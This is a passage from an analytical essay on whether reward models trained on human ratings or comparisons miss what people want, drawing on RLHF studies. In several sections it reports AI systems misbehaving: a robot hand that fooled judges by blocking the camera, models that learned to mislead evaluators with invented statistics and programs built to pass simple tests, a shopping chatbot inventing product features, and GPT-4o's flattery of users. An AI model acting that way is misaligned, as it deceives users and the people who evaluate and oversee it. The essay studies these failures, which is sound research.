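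Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings with both answers in view, which helps separate the effect of the scale from the effect of seeing the other answer. In 58% of 500 comparisons, these ratings gave a different result from ratings of each answer on its own. Seeing the other answer may therefore matter, but measuring how much would require knowing how often two rounds of separate ratings would disagree.

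Annotators' explanations don't reveal a simple rule for how ratings and comparisons differ. In one case, people rated a denser answer higher but preferred accuracy when they compared the answers, as in the example of A and B. In another, people who compared the answers chose the denser one, while those who rated it marked it down. The two formats conflicted more often when the answers were similar in quality, and ratings were further apart when the formats picked the same winner than when they picked opposite ones.

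The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from the language model GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a rival system, the selected answers won 39% of the time with the ratings model and 45% with the comparison model, up from 34% with no reward model. When people rated the answers instead, the improvements were about 5 points with the ratings model and 4 with the comparison model. Comparisons therefore looked like clearly better training data only when the evaluation also used comparisons.

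### Teaching people how to answer

Since the question influences the answer, a developer could design the question to get answers that suit the training method. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short stretches of two routes. The stretch that collects more points may not show better driving, so an algorithm that learns from comparisons has to be built on an assumption about whether people are judging the points or the driving.

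The researchers showed some participants the relevant totals and trained others to work them out. Both methods clearly moved people's choices towards the intended standard. For a third set of participants, they changed only the question, replacing the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. Rewording had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant only for the question about outcomes, but with nine people per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, another rewording moved people significantly towards a standard that the researchers hadn't intended.

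The new question also changed the reward that an algorithm learned. When the algorithm assumed the standard the question suggested, the learned reward led to nearly perfect play more often. But when people learned to judge the routes by points collected, the algorithm learned a worse reward from their choices, even though those choices fitted that standard better.

In this game, people's goals existed before the question because the researchers had supplied them. Their choices still changed because each question required a different judgement about the same goals. Likewise, an annotator whose choice changes with the wording may have settled views but be answering different questions, such as which response is more accurate or which she would rather read.

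### Which judgements are steady

The most direct check is to have people repeat their comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to questions they had themselves asked ChatGPT, and three days later judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

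Ignoring ties, people would agree with themselves 68% of the time if they picked their favourite with a probability of 0.8 each time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same rate would result if they had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest, because 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Every answer carries some information about a preference in the first case, whereas nearly two-thirds of the answers are non-attitudes in the second. A third round wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. With four rounds, all the answers would match 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. It would therefore take many repetitions to tell a weak preference from none.

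Averages over many people can be steady even when individuals waver. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests where people prefer to see advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split annotators' judgements into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But a bias that all annotators share would appear in both halves, and so would a firm 60-40 split between people who favour A and people who favour B.

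Annotators' judgements are probably most consistent when one answer plainly fails, for example because it is gibberish. Even then, annotators sometimes give a high score to a chatbot that has only repeated the user's words, but a developer can reasonably treat this as a lapse of attention. Developers learn little from scores for replies to greetings and thanks, except that the replies were acceptable. When a prompt involves contested values or specialist knowledge, individual scores can depend heavily on wording, although the average may not.

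Verdicts on close pairs such as A and B vary most with the format, the annotator and the day. A reward model that disagrees with one recorded choice on such a pair may have missed only what one person happened to pick that time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* therefore tests its model only on pairs where people called one answer much better. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the close pairs, where reversed labels did the most damage in Wu's experiment.

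## Which reward-model failures are misses, and of what

Critics usually complain about bigger failures than misranking one pair of closely matched responses. Reward models have given high scores to summaries that people rejected, answers that were wrong, and answers that were merely long or flattering. Critics tend to describe all of these as failures to capture what people want, but they aren't all alike under the five views of preference.

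Suppose a reward model scores answer Y above answer X, and a critic says this is wrong. Three tests, applied in order, help classify the complaint.

1. Ask people the same question again about X and Y. If they choose X, the reward model has failed to predict the kind of answer it was trained to predict. This is a prediction failure.
2. If they choose Y, tell them any relevant fact they were missing and ask again. If they switch to X, the reward model has learned a factual mistake.
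3. If they still choose Y, ask in another format. If X now wins, the formats conflict even though nobody lacks a fact.

If Y wins every time, the critic has probably just found a taste they don't share.

A reward model fails at prediction if it ranks gibberish above both A and B, or if it adds points for length after training on choices that favoured the short answer. If a developer instead trains the model on ratings and it ranks B over A, the conflict is between the ratings and the choices.

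### Summaries that people rejected

The clearest prediction failure appears in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. To find out how hard they could optimise against an early version of it, they trained a range of summarising systems, with penalties ranging from weak to strong for moving away from the starting point. Annotators then compared each system's summaries with ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

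Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. As optimisation continued, annotators liked them less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the annotators' choices.

Annotators were making the same kind of comparison that had produced the training data, but the optimised summaries were unlike the ones in that data. On more ordinary text, reward models of this kind agreed with annotators about as often as annotators agreed with each other. For a later version judging news summaries, the rates were 66.5% and 66.9%.

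All five views can count this as a miss. Psychologists who think people construct preferences can say that the annotators had no opinion of these summaries until they read them, but the model was still wrong because it was supposed to match the result of a comparison. It also got people's dispositions wrong, and people can't sensibly be interpreted as wanting summaries they keep turning down. Even if comparisons are biased against such summaries, as someone who believes in a stable preference might suppose, the model learned its scoring from comparisons, so it could have been right only by luck.

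Bernheim and Rangel's standard is the hardest to apply, because Stiennon and colleagues report averages from one format. By that standard, the model has certainly missed a preference only when a summary is so bad that people would reject it however they were asked.

Prediction failures, which the sceptical argument allows for, can be harder to catch than it implies. Testing the model on comparisons held out of training wouldn't have been enough here, because such comparisons usually involve the same sort of text as the training data. The model went wrong on text that only appeared once a system had optimised against it.

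### When the standard is another model

Human comparisons are expensive, so researchers who study over-optimisation often use a model in place of people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the smaller models.

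One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. The gold score then followed the formula

gold score = d(α - βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the small model, and d measures how far the selection moves the output from its starting point. For this method, d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n). The gold score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

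Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the small model learns patterns that hold in its training data but not elsewhere. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the model could learn to reward length and keep rewarding it long after extra length stopped helping. Noise alone wouldn't explain the fall. Suppose the small model's score were the gold score plus an independent random error, with the gold score and the error normally distributed with the same spread. The gold score would then rise by half a point on average for each extra point of the small model's score, so it would rise more slowly but never drop.

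This is good evidence about how a proxy diverges from the source of its labels. It doesn't settle anything about human preferences, because nobody asked people whether the answers with low gold scores were worse. The gold standard exists because the researchers chose it, like the true rewards that Karwowski and colleagues drew at random. It is also a reward model, so people's judgments could contradict it. The experiment shows one model missing another model's ranking, which Steiner calls Relative Goodhart. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also differ from what people intend, and that their experiment doesn't capture this.

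Some later work has the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies training methods that have no separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgments as its gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the point at which raising the proxy reward lowers the "true reward", which assumes that a true reward exists.

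### A robot hand that seemed to grasp

In Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which showed better behaviour. They could also call a tie or say that they couldn't compare the clips. The researchers left the pairs that annotators couldn't compare out of the data, although the trained reward model would still rank them.

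OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a failure of this method with a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot put its hand between the camera and the object, and the people judging the clips mistakenly thought it was holding the object. They lacked a fact, which was how far the hand was from the object. This wasn't a prediction failure, because they would probably have given the same verdict if asked again. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easy to judge.

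The judges' choice of that clip doesn't show that they prefer fake grasping, just as Tony's dinner at Bella Napoli doesn't show that he likes it better than Vesuvio. Anyone who believes in stable preferences would call the choice an ordinary mistake. If preferences are dispositions, the relevant one is to choose a real grasp when the judge can see which grasp is real. An interpreter would attribute the choice to a false belief, and Bernheim and Rangel would exclude it because the judges misread their options.

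The judges plausibly wanted the same thing throughout and learned from the white lines which clip showed it. Someone who thinks that preferences are constructed could say instead that the judges formed a preference for the clip they had chosen, seen from that angle, and that the reward model matched it. This is less plausible, because the white lines would then have given them a new preference for grasping, when grasping had been the task all along. On the first reading, all five views imply that the reward model missed a preference, even though it matched the judges' answers.

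### Whether people wanted the correct answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found something similar with text. They had people judge the outputs of two small language models before and after training. For the first model, 35 evaluators read a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and its argument for it. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 if right and $1.50 if wrong. For the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

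| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Score from a general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Score from a reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

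The last two columns cover only the cases that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely improved correctness, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Evaluators spent at least as long on the later outputs, so laziness doesn't explain the change. One trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The other wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators thought of. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

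Only the first two rows involve a reward model. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

These models may not have missed a preference. The researchers asked evaluators what was correct, not what they preferred, so the evaluators got a fact wrong. The models would have failed to track the truth even if nobody had any preferences. A critic who says they also missed a preference has to add that people want correct answers to such questions.

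This is a safe assumption here, because hardly anyone who asks what a passage says wants invented statistics. It also fits within the limits Slovic puts on the constructed view, since preferring a true answer to a false one, other things being equal, involves no trade-off. But someone might prefer a clear explanation with a small slip to a flawless one they can't follow. And though a wrong conclusion spoiled the whole answer in Wen and colleagues' experiment, learning that a long reply contains one wrong date might not change anybody's verdict.

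The direct way to find out is to supply the fact and ask again, as Liang, Hu and colleagues did in *RLHS* (2025). Their chatbots advised shoppers choosing among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The researchers trained one chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation, and another on feedback given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. They used a language model in place of shoppers during training, then tested the chatbots on people.

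| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

An outcome scored -1 if the shopper bought a product that lacked a feature they required, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

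Shoppers rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought, after which the ratings differed by more than a point. A reward model that reproduced the first ratings would have missed what the shoppers wanted. The later ratings may partly reflect annoyance at a bad purchase, but annoyance at a chatbot for inventing a feature seems like a fair reason to rate it lower. The five views agree here for the same reasons as in the robot hand case.

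### Three sources of length bias

Length bias can belong in any of the three groups, and one reward model may have more than one kind.

Stiennon and colleagues had annotators make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited version. Overall, people preferred it 84.1% of the time and the largest reward model 82.8%. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time but the reward model only 62.6%, so the model must have disagreed with the person in at least 13.8% of those cases. Some of that could be ordinary disagreement between judges, but the model mostly differed by favouring the longer version. This part of its bias toward longer summaries is a prediction failure, and counts as a miss for the same reasons as the rejected summaries did.

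A 2026 result suggests that annotators needn't be responsible for a reward model's bias towards long answers. When Wu trained a reward model on labels that were pure noise, the correlation between its scores and answer length was 0.39, compared with 0.16 when the original labels were used. Annotators' preferences can't have caused the first model's bias, because the noise labels didn't reflect them.

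Removing the effect of length doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise, either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more on length, but that correcting for length didn't stop over-optimisation and might have made it worse. GPT-4 judged the outputs, so this is again a comparison between models.

Some of the preference for length does seem to come from people. Annotators preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' best system to those written by Reddit users, partly because the system's were longer. Controlling for length lowered its win rate by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Stiennon and colleagues don't treat those five points as an error, since the right length depends on how someone wants to trade brevity against coverage.

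An annotator might also choose a long answer because she assumes it is better researched. If she changes her mind when she learns that the extra paragraphs repeat the first one, her original choice rested on a factual mistake. She can make the same mistake with headings and bullet points, which can look like a sign of care. The views disagree only about the rest of length bias, which is a conflict between formats, as with A and B.

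### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

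OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, its standard evaluations looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

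The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that users in the trial preferred the update's responses and were more likely to come back every day. After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update. Neither account gives figures for the trial, so it is hard to tell how strong the preference was.

This doesn't look like a prediction failure, at least for the signal based on users' ratings, because the new users OpenAI asked liked what the training had produced. But the flattery must have misled some people about the facts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto he had invented a formula that would break the internet. If someone gives such praise a thumbs-up because he believes it, he would presumably withdraw the rating on learning that the praise was false. The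 reward signal would then have missed what he wanted, just as the robot's reward signal missed the real grasp its judges wanted.

The remaining case is people who knew they were being flattered. There is only weak evidence that the thumbs-up button and the complaints were two formats that produced opposite preferences. The trial participants, the expert testers and the users who complained were largely different people. The testers were also judging the model against OpenAI's written guidelines, which discourage sycophancy. Neither account shows that any individual liked the replies in one format and disliked them in another.

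People may have wanted different things. When OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default in August 2025, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had already conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

Still, a single user's responses could conflict. Suppose she knows the praise is empty. She gives flattering replies a thumbs-up when she rates them alone, but picks the blunt reply when she sees both. A reward model trained on her ratings scores the flattering reply higher. The five views differ on whether that score misses a preference and, if so, which one.

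| View of preference | Has the reward model missed her preference? |
|---|---|
| Made when she is asked | No, because it matches the preference that rating produced |
| Stable beneath her answers | Yes if she really prefers the blunt reply, but her answers can't show whether she does |
| A disposition that depends on context | It has missed one disposition and matched another |
| The best interpretation of her behaviour | Yes if the rest of her behaviour clearly favours bluntness, no if it clearly favours flattery, and otherwise there is no answer |
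| Unambiguous choice | No, because neither reply ranks above the other |

The constructed view and the standard of unambiguous choice coincide in clearing the model, but for different reasons.

### Liking a reply and disliking the habit

Some apparent conflicts in users' judgments of flattery may not be real conflicts. A user who enjoys one compliment but complains about a chatbot that never stops giving them is judging a single reply in the first case and the chatbot's habit in the second.

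A more recent case shows the difference. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this mainly to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem that contained neither. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as other responses.

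Those figures show what the signal rewarded, but not whether people who had chosen the Nerdy personality disagreed with it, so they don't make this a prediction failure. The goblins also spread to replies outside that personality, where OpenAI never applied the signal. Because the signal hadn't ranked those replies, the fault there lay in how the training carried over, not in the ranking.

OpenAI says that one "little goblin" could be charming, and that the habit became hard to miss only as the goblins multiplied. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect such repetition. Suppose a user values k flattering replies out of every hundred at k - 0.05k². She likes the first, would be happiest with ten, and would rather have none than more than twenty. If the reward model gives every flattering reply one extra point, a system optimised against it will flatter her in all hundred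 replies, which she values at -400.

Her answers have been consistent, and she might say the same thing about the habit in every format. The training could then count as having missed her preference on all five views, even though she would have given any one of those replies a thumbs-up on its own. To find this out, a developer would have to show people many replies together and ask about the whole set.

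## Whether any way of asking deserves to be the standard

A user might give an empty compliment a thumbs-up but pick the blunt reply when she sees both, and missing information doesn't explain the difference. A critic who says that a model trained on her ratings has missed what she wants must explain why her side-by-side choice should count for more than her rating. A format whose answers should count for more in this way would be a privileged elicitation. To see whether one exists, suppose that annotators already know responses A and B are both accurate, so the two differ only in length and polish.

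### Answers with real consequences

Economists usually trust binding answers, because someone who must take what she chooses, or sell at the price she names, has a reason to think carefully and answer honestly. A developer could give annotators a similar reason by making them use the answer they favour to do a task.

Making answers binding doesn't settle which way of asking should be the standard, because choices and prices can both be binding. The gamblers in Las Vegas played with their own money both when choosing between bets and when pricing them, and their preferences still reversed. Students' binding offers for wine still varied with their social security numbers. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein suggest in *Making Better Decisions* that people find such seemingly easy questions hard because they may have no well-defined preference to consult.

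An answer can also have serious consequences without measuring what anyone would give up. Jurors setting punitive damages and survey respondents stating what they would pay for a public good both answer in dollars. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions* that both answers are better understood as expressions of attitudes than as economic preferences.

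Raising the stakes discourages careless judgments in every format, but it gives no reason to prefer one format over another. An annotator who has to work with the answer she favours may end up with A if she picks from the pair and B if she rates the two answers.

### Seeing both answers at once

Comparison has a better claim to be the standard, because it shows people what each option lacks. The usual example, which McKenzie and colleagues borrowed from the psychologist Christopher Hsee, involves two job applicants. People rate the one with good grades higher when they each see only one applicant, but rate the one with programming experience higher when they see both. Hsee and his colleagues attribute the reversal to how easy each feature is to judge without a second applicant.

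Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie tested whether the second applicant does more than supply that missing knowledge. Some people saw one or both applicants and estimated how many programs low, average and high applicants would have written. The researchers then gave these estimates to other people, each of whom saw only one applicant. The salaries this second group offered reproduced the reversal, although no one in the group had compared the two applicants.

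If that result carries over to chatbots, a comparison is one way of giving annotators a fact, and a developer could give the same fact to people who rate answers one at a time. For example, the developer could tell an annotator, before she rates B, that a few sentences would have answered the question. If she then gave B a lower rating, her original rating rested on missing information, and the difference in format alone did not cause the conflict. If she still rated B above A, the comparison must be affecting her rating in some other way, such as by drawing her attention to length, and people who defend comparisons would have to explain why she should give length that much attention.

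They would also have to answer the objection that people usually live with one option at a time. A shopper may pay extra for a difference between two televisions that she can see only when they are side by side, and never notice it at home. Most chatbot users also see a single reply, and an A that they never read doesn't spoil their enjoyment of B. The objection is strong for enjoyment but weaker for time, since B takes longer to read whether or not the user knows A was possible.

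If comparison is the standard, A wins 60 to 40, and the model that ranks B first is wrong. But the argument for using comparison as the standard is strongest when raters lack information, and the annotators here are assumed to have the facts about both answers.

### Building a preference carefully

Perhaps both quick formats are poor, and the standard should be what people say after proper help. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, begin by observing that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. An annotator may value her time and enjoy good prose without ever having decided how much of one she would trade for the other.

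This gives a mixed answer to the question in the title of Baruch Fischhoff's paper, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* Respondents do hold values, but often not the specific one a survey asks about. Fischhoff divides the task into four parts: someone specifies the question, and the respondent understands its terms, derives a value for this case from more basic ones, and expresses it publicly. Annotation can go wrong at any of these steps. An annotator may not know whose needs to consider or what "helpful" covers, or she may have a clear view but not know whether to score it 5 or 6.

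Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, call for a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults in how people construct a preference. A developer could similarly reject a verdict because the annotator ignored half the relevant features or never considered the alternative, without claiming to know which verdict is right.

There is little evidence that a more deliberate way of asking works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a trial of one such procedure with two managers of oyster habitats, whose resulting weights seemed free of the prominence effect. The trial shows that the procedure can be carried out, but two people are too few to show that it would give others steadier preferences.

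The helper also has a lot of power. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, record the complaint that surveys about the environment leave out important information, but someone has to decide which information is important. If an annotator uses a worksheet to score each answer out of 10 for brevity and polish, and the scores are added up, whoever designed the worksheet has decided that only those two qualities count and that they count equally.

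| | Brevity | Polish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A wins. If the developer then splits polish into tone and layout, and she gives A 5 and B 8 on each, B wins 20 to 19, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. A good code would require her to check whether the two new lines should together count twice as much as the old one, but she can't answer that without knowing the trade-off that the worksheet was meant to help her find.

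Guided reflection is probably better than a hurried rating at revealing what an annotator has overlooked. It doesn't favour A or B in advance, and two competent guides could lead her to different answers.

### Letting people correct themselves

Respondents could also decide for themselves which of their answers was the mistake. In 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory. Under that rule, the sure-thing principle, people should ignore any part of two gambles that is the same in both. For instance, if tickets 26 to 100 in a lottery pay the same whichever gamble someone picks, changing that shared payment shouldn't change the pick. Savage reconsidered, changed one of his choices, and wrote, "I have corrected an error."

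In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave Allais's puzzle to 29 people, showed them an argument against their choices, and let them choose again. Breaking Savage's axiom remained the most common pattern. The choices were hypothetical, but researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's, so the number of people breaking it went from 60 to 61.

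Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result more favourable to Savage by showing people where their choices conflicted with principles they had accepted. They offered 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, including transitivity. Accepting a rule meant that it would determine one of the person's choices between gambles, for money. About 85% accepted each rule, while only about 10% accepted its opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". People then chose between gambles themselves, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

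| Rule accepted and then broken | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| All six rules together | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposites together | 20% | 35% | 33% |

People who changed something usually sided with the sensible rules, which suggests that they regarded many of their choices as mistakes. The result was less clear when Nielsen and Rehbeck tested one of the more complicated rules online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. Some were probably confused, or deferring to whatever rule was on the screen.

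Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design had made the rules look too appealing, partly by presenting them next to absurd opposites. They removed the opposites, called each rule a "choice assistant", and showed people all their choices about a rule together. They also let everyone revise, including people who had rejected the rule at the start. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional.

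Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers count. When Herweg and colleagues kept only people who had accepted a rule at the outset, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of transitivity violations classed as intentional fell from 73% to 43%. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They conclude that people see their violations of only two of the six rules as mistakes. One is transitivity, and the other requires someone who chooses an option from three to choose it again when one of the rejected options is removed.

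Even when people do correct themselves, consistency alone doesn't settle what they should prefer, as with Joe in the cafeteria. An annotator who chose A but rated B higher might agree that she should choose whichever answer she rates higher. She could then change either her choice or her rating, and the principle doesn't determine which. If most annotators who saw the conflict lowered their rating of B, and almost none switched their choice, that would be a real argument for A. None of these experiments tested for such a pattern.

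### Asking which answer to trust

Suppose an annotator's side-by-side comparison conflicts with her separate ratings, and when a developer asks which she trusts, she chooses the comparison. The developer's question is itself a side-by-side comparison of the two methods. If she had rated each method alone from 1 to 7, she might have scored the rating method higher. Any question meant to settle that conflict would also need a format.

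Any attempt to privilege a format by asking people faces the regress that Bernheim and Rangel noticed, because that question must also be asked in some format. This includes asking people how they want an AI system to model them. The problem also arises in practice. Nielsen and Rehbeck, and separately Herweg and colleagues, asked people to judge their own choices. The two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether most violations were mistakes because they asked and counted differently.

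One reply is to stop asking once further questions no longer change the answer. Suppose the annotator favours the comparison whether she chooses between the methods or rates them, and still favours it a month later and after hearing the best case for each side. Then nobody can cite another of her answers against it. A later question could still overturn her verdict, but that possibility alone is a weak objection.

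Whether people reach such a point is an empirical question, and the experiments give some reason for doubt. The two arguments in Osnabrück moved people in opposite directions and left about as many on each side as before. People may also stop revising because they are tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, in which people had to pay $1 to make a choice that a rule could make for them, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who waited for annotators to stop changing their answers might only be measuring how long they are willing to keep revising.

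### Choosing a format by its use

The other reply is that the standard comes from outside the annotator's answers. Payne and colleagues hold that a building code must depend on the purpose of the valuation, and they distinguish design from prediction. A researcher predicting what shoppers will buy should presumably copy the conditions in the shop, including the distractions, whereas one designing a policy that people will live with for years would want the judgement they reach with time and help.

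On this approach, a chatbot that shows one reply at a time gives the developer a reason to use single ratings, which favour B. A writing tool that offers two drafts gives a reason to use comparisons, which favour A. Neither format closely resembles how someone uses an assistant they consult fifty times a day, so it would be better to ask them after a week of answers like A and a week of answers like B.

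This stops the regress, because the developer doesn't have to ask annotators which format is best in general. It also means a critic can claim only that the model misses what people want from a tool of this kind, not what they want in general. I think a critic can't defend a stronger claim for a pair like A and B.

It also leaves much to whoever decides what the tool is for, normally the developer who trains the reward model. Suppose people have no stable preference between two close answers, so that each of five formats is equally likely to favour either answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one format agrees with the model is 1 - (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. A developer who picks the standard after seeing the model's scores can therefore nearly always find one that the model meets. Even without such a search, training and testing a model in the same format can make it look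 good, as happened with comparisons in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

A developer can avoid this by stating the use and the format before training, and by publishing how the model does in at least one other format. Critics can then check whether the format fits the use. It doesn't fit if, for example, a developer says that its chatbot is for quick answers but collects ratings from annotators who are in no hurry. The model that ranks B first may then match every rating and still fail the standard implied by the developer's stated use.

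If the developer says instead that the chatbot is for people who enjoy a long, well-written reply, single ratings are a reasonable standard and ranking B first is not a miss. Critics can still object to building such a chatbot, but more annotation won't settle that argument. Gibberish would still be the wrong answer for any purpose a developer could seriously claim.
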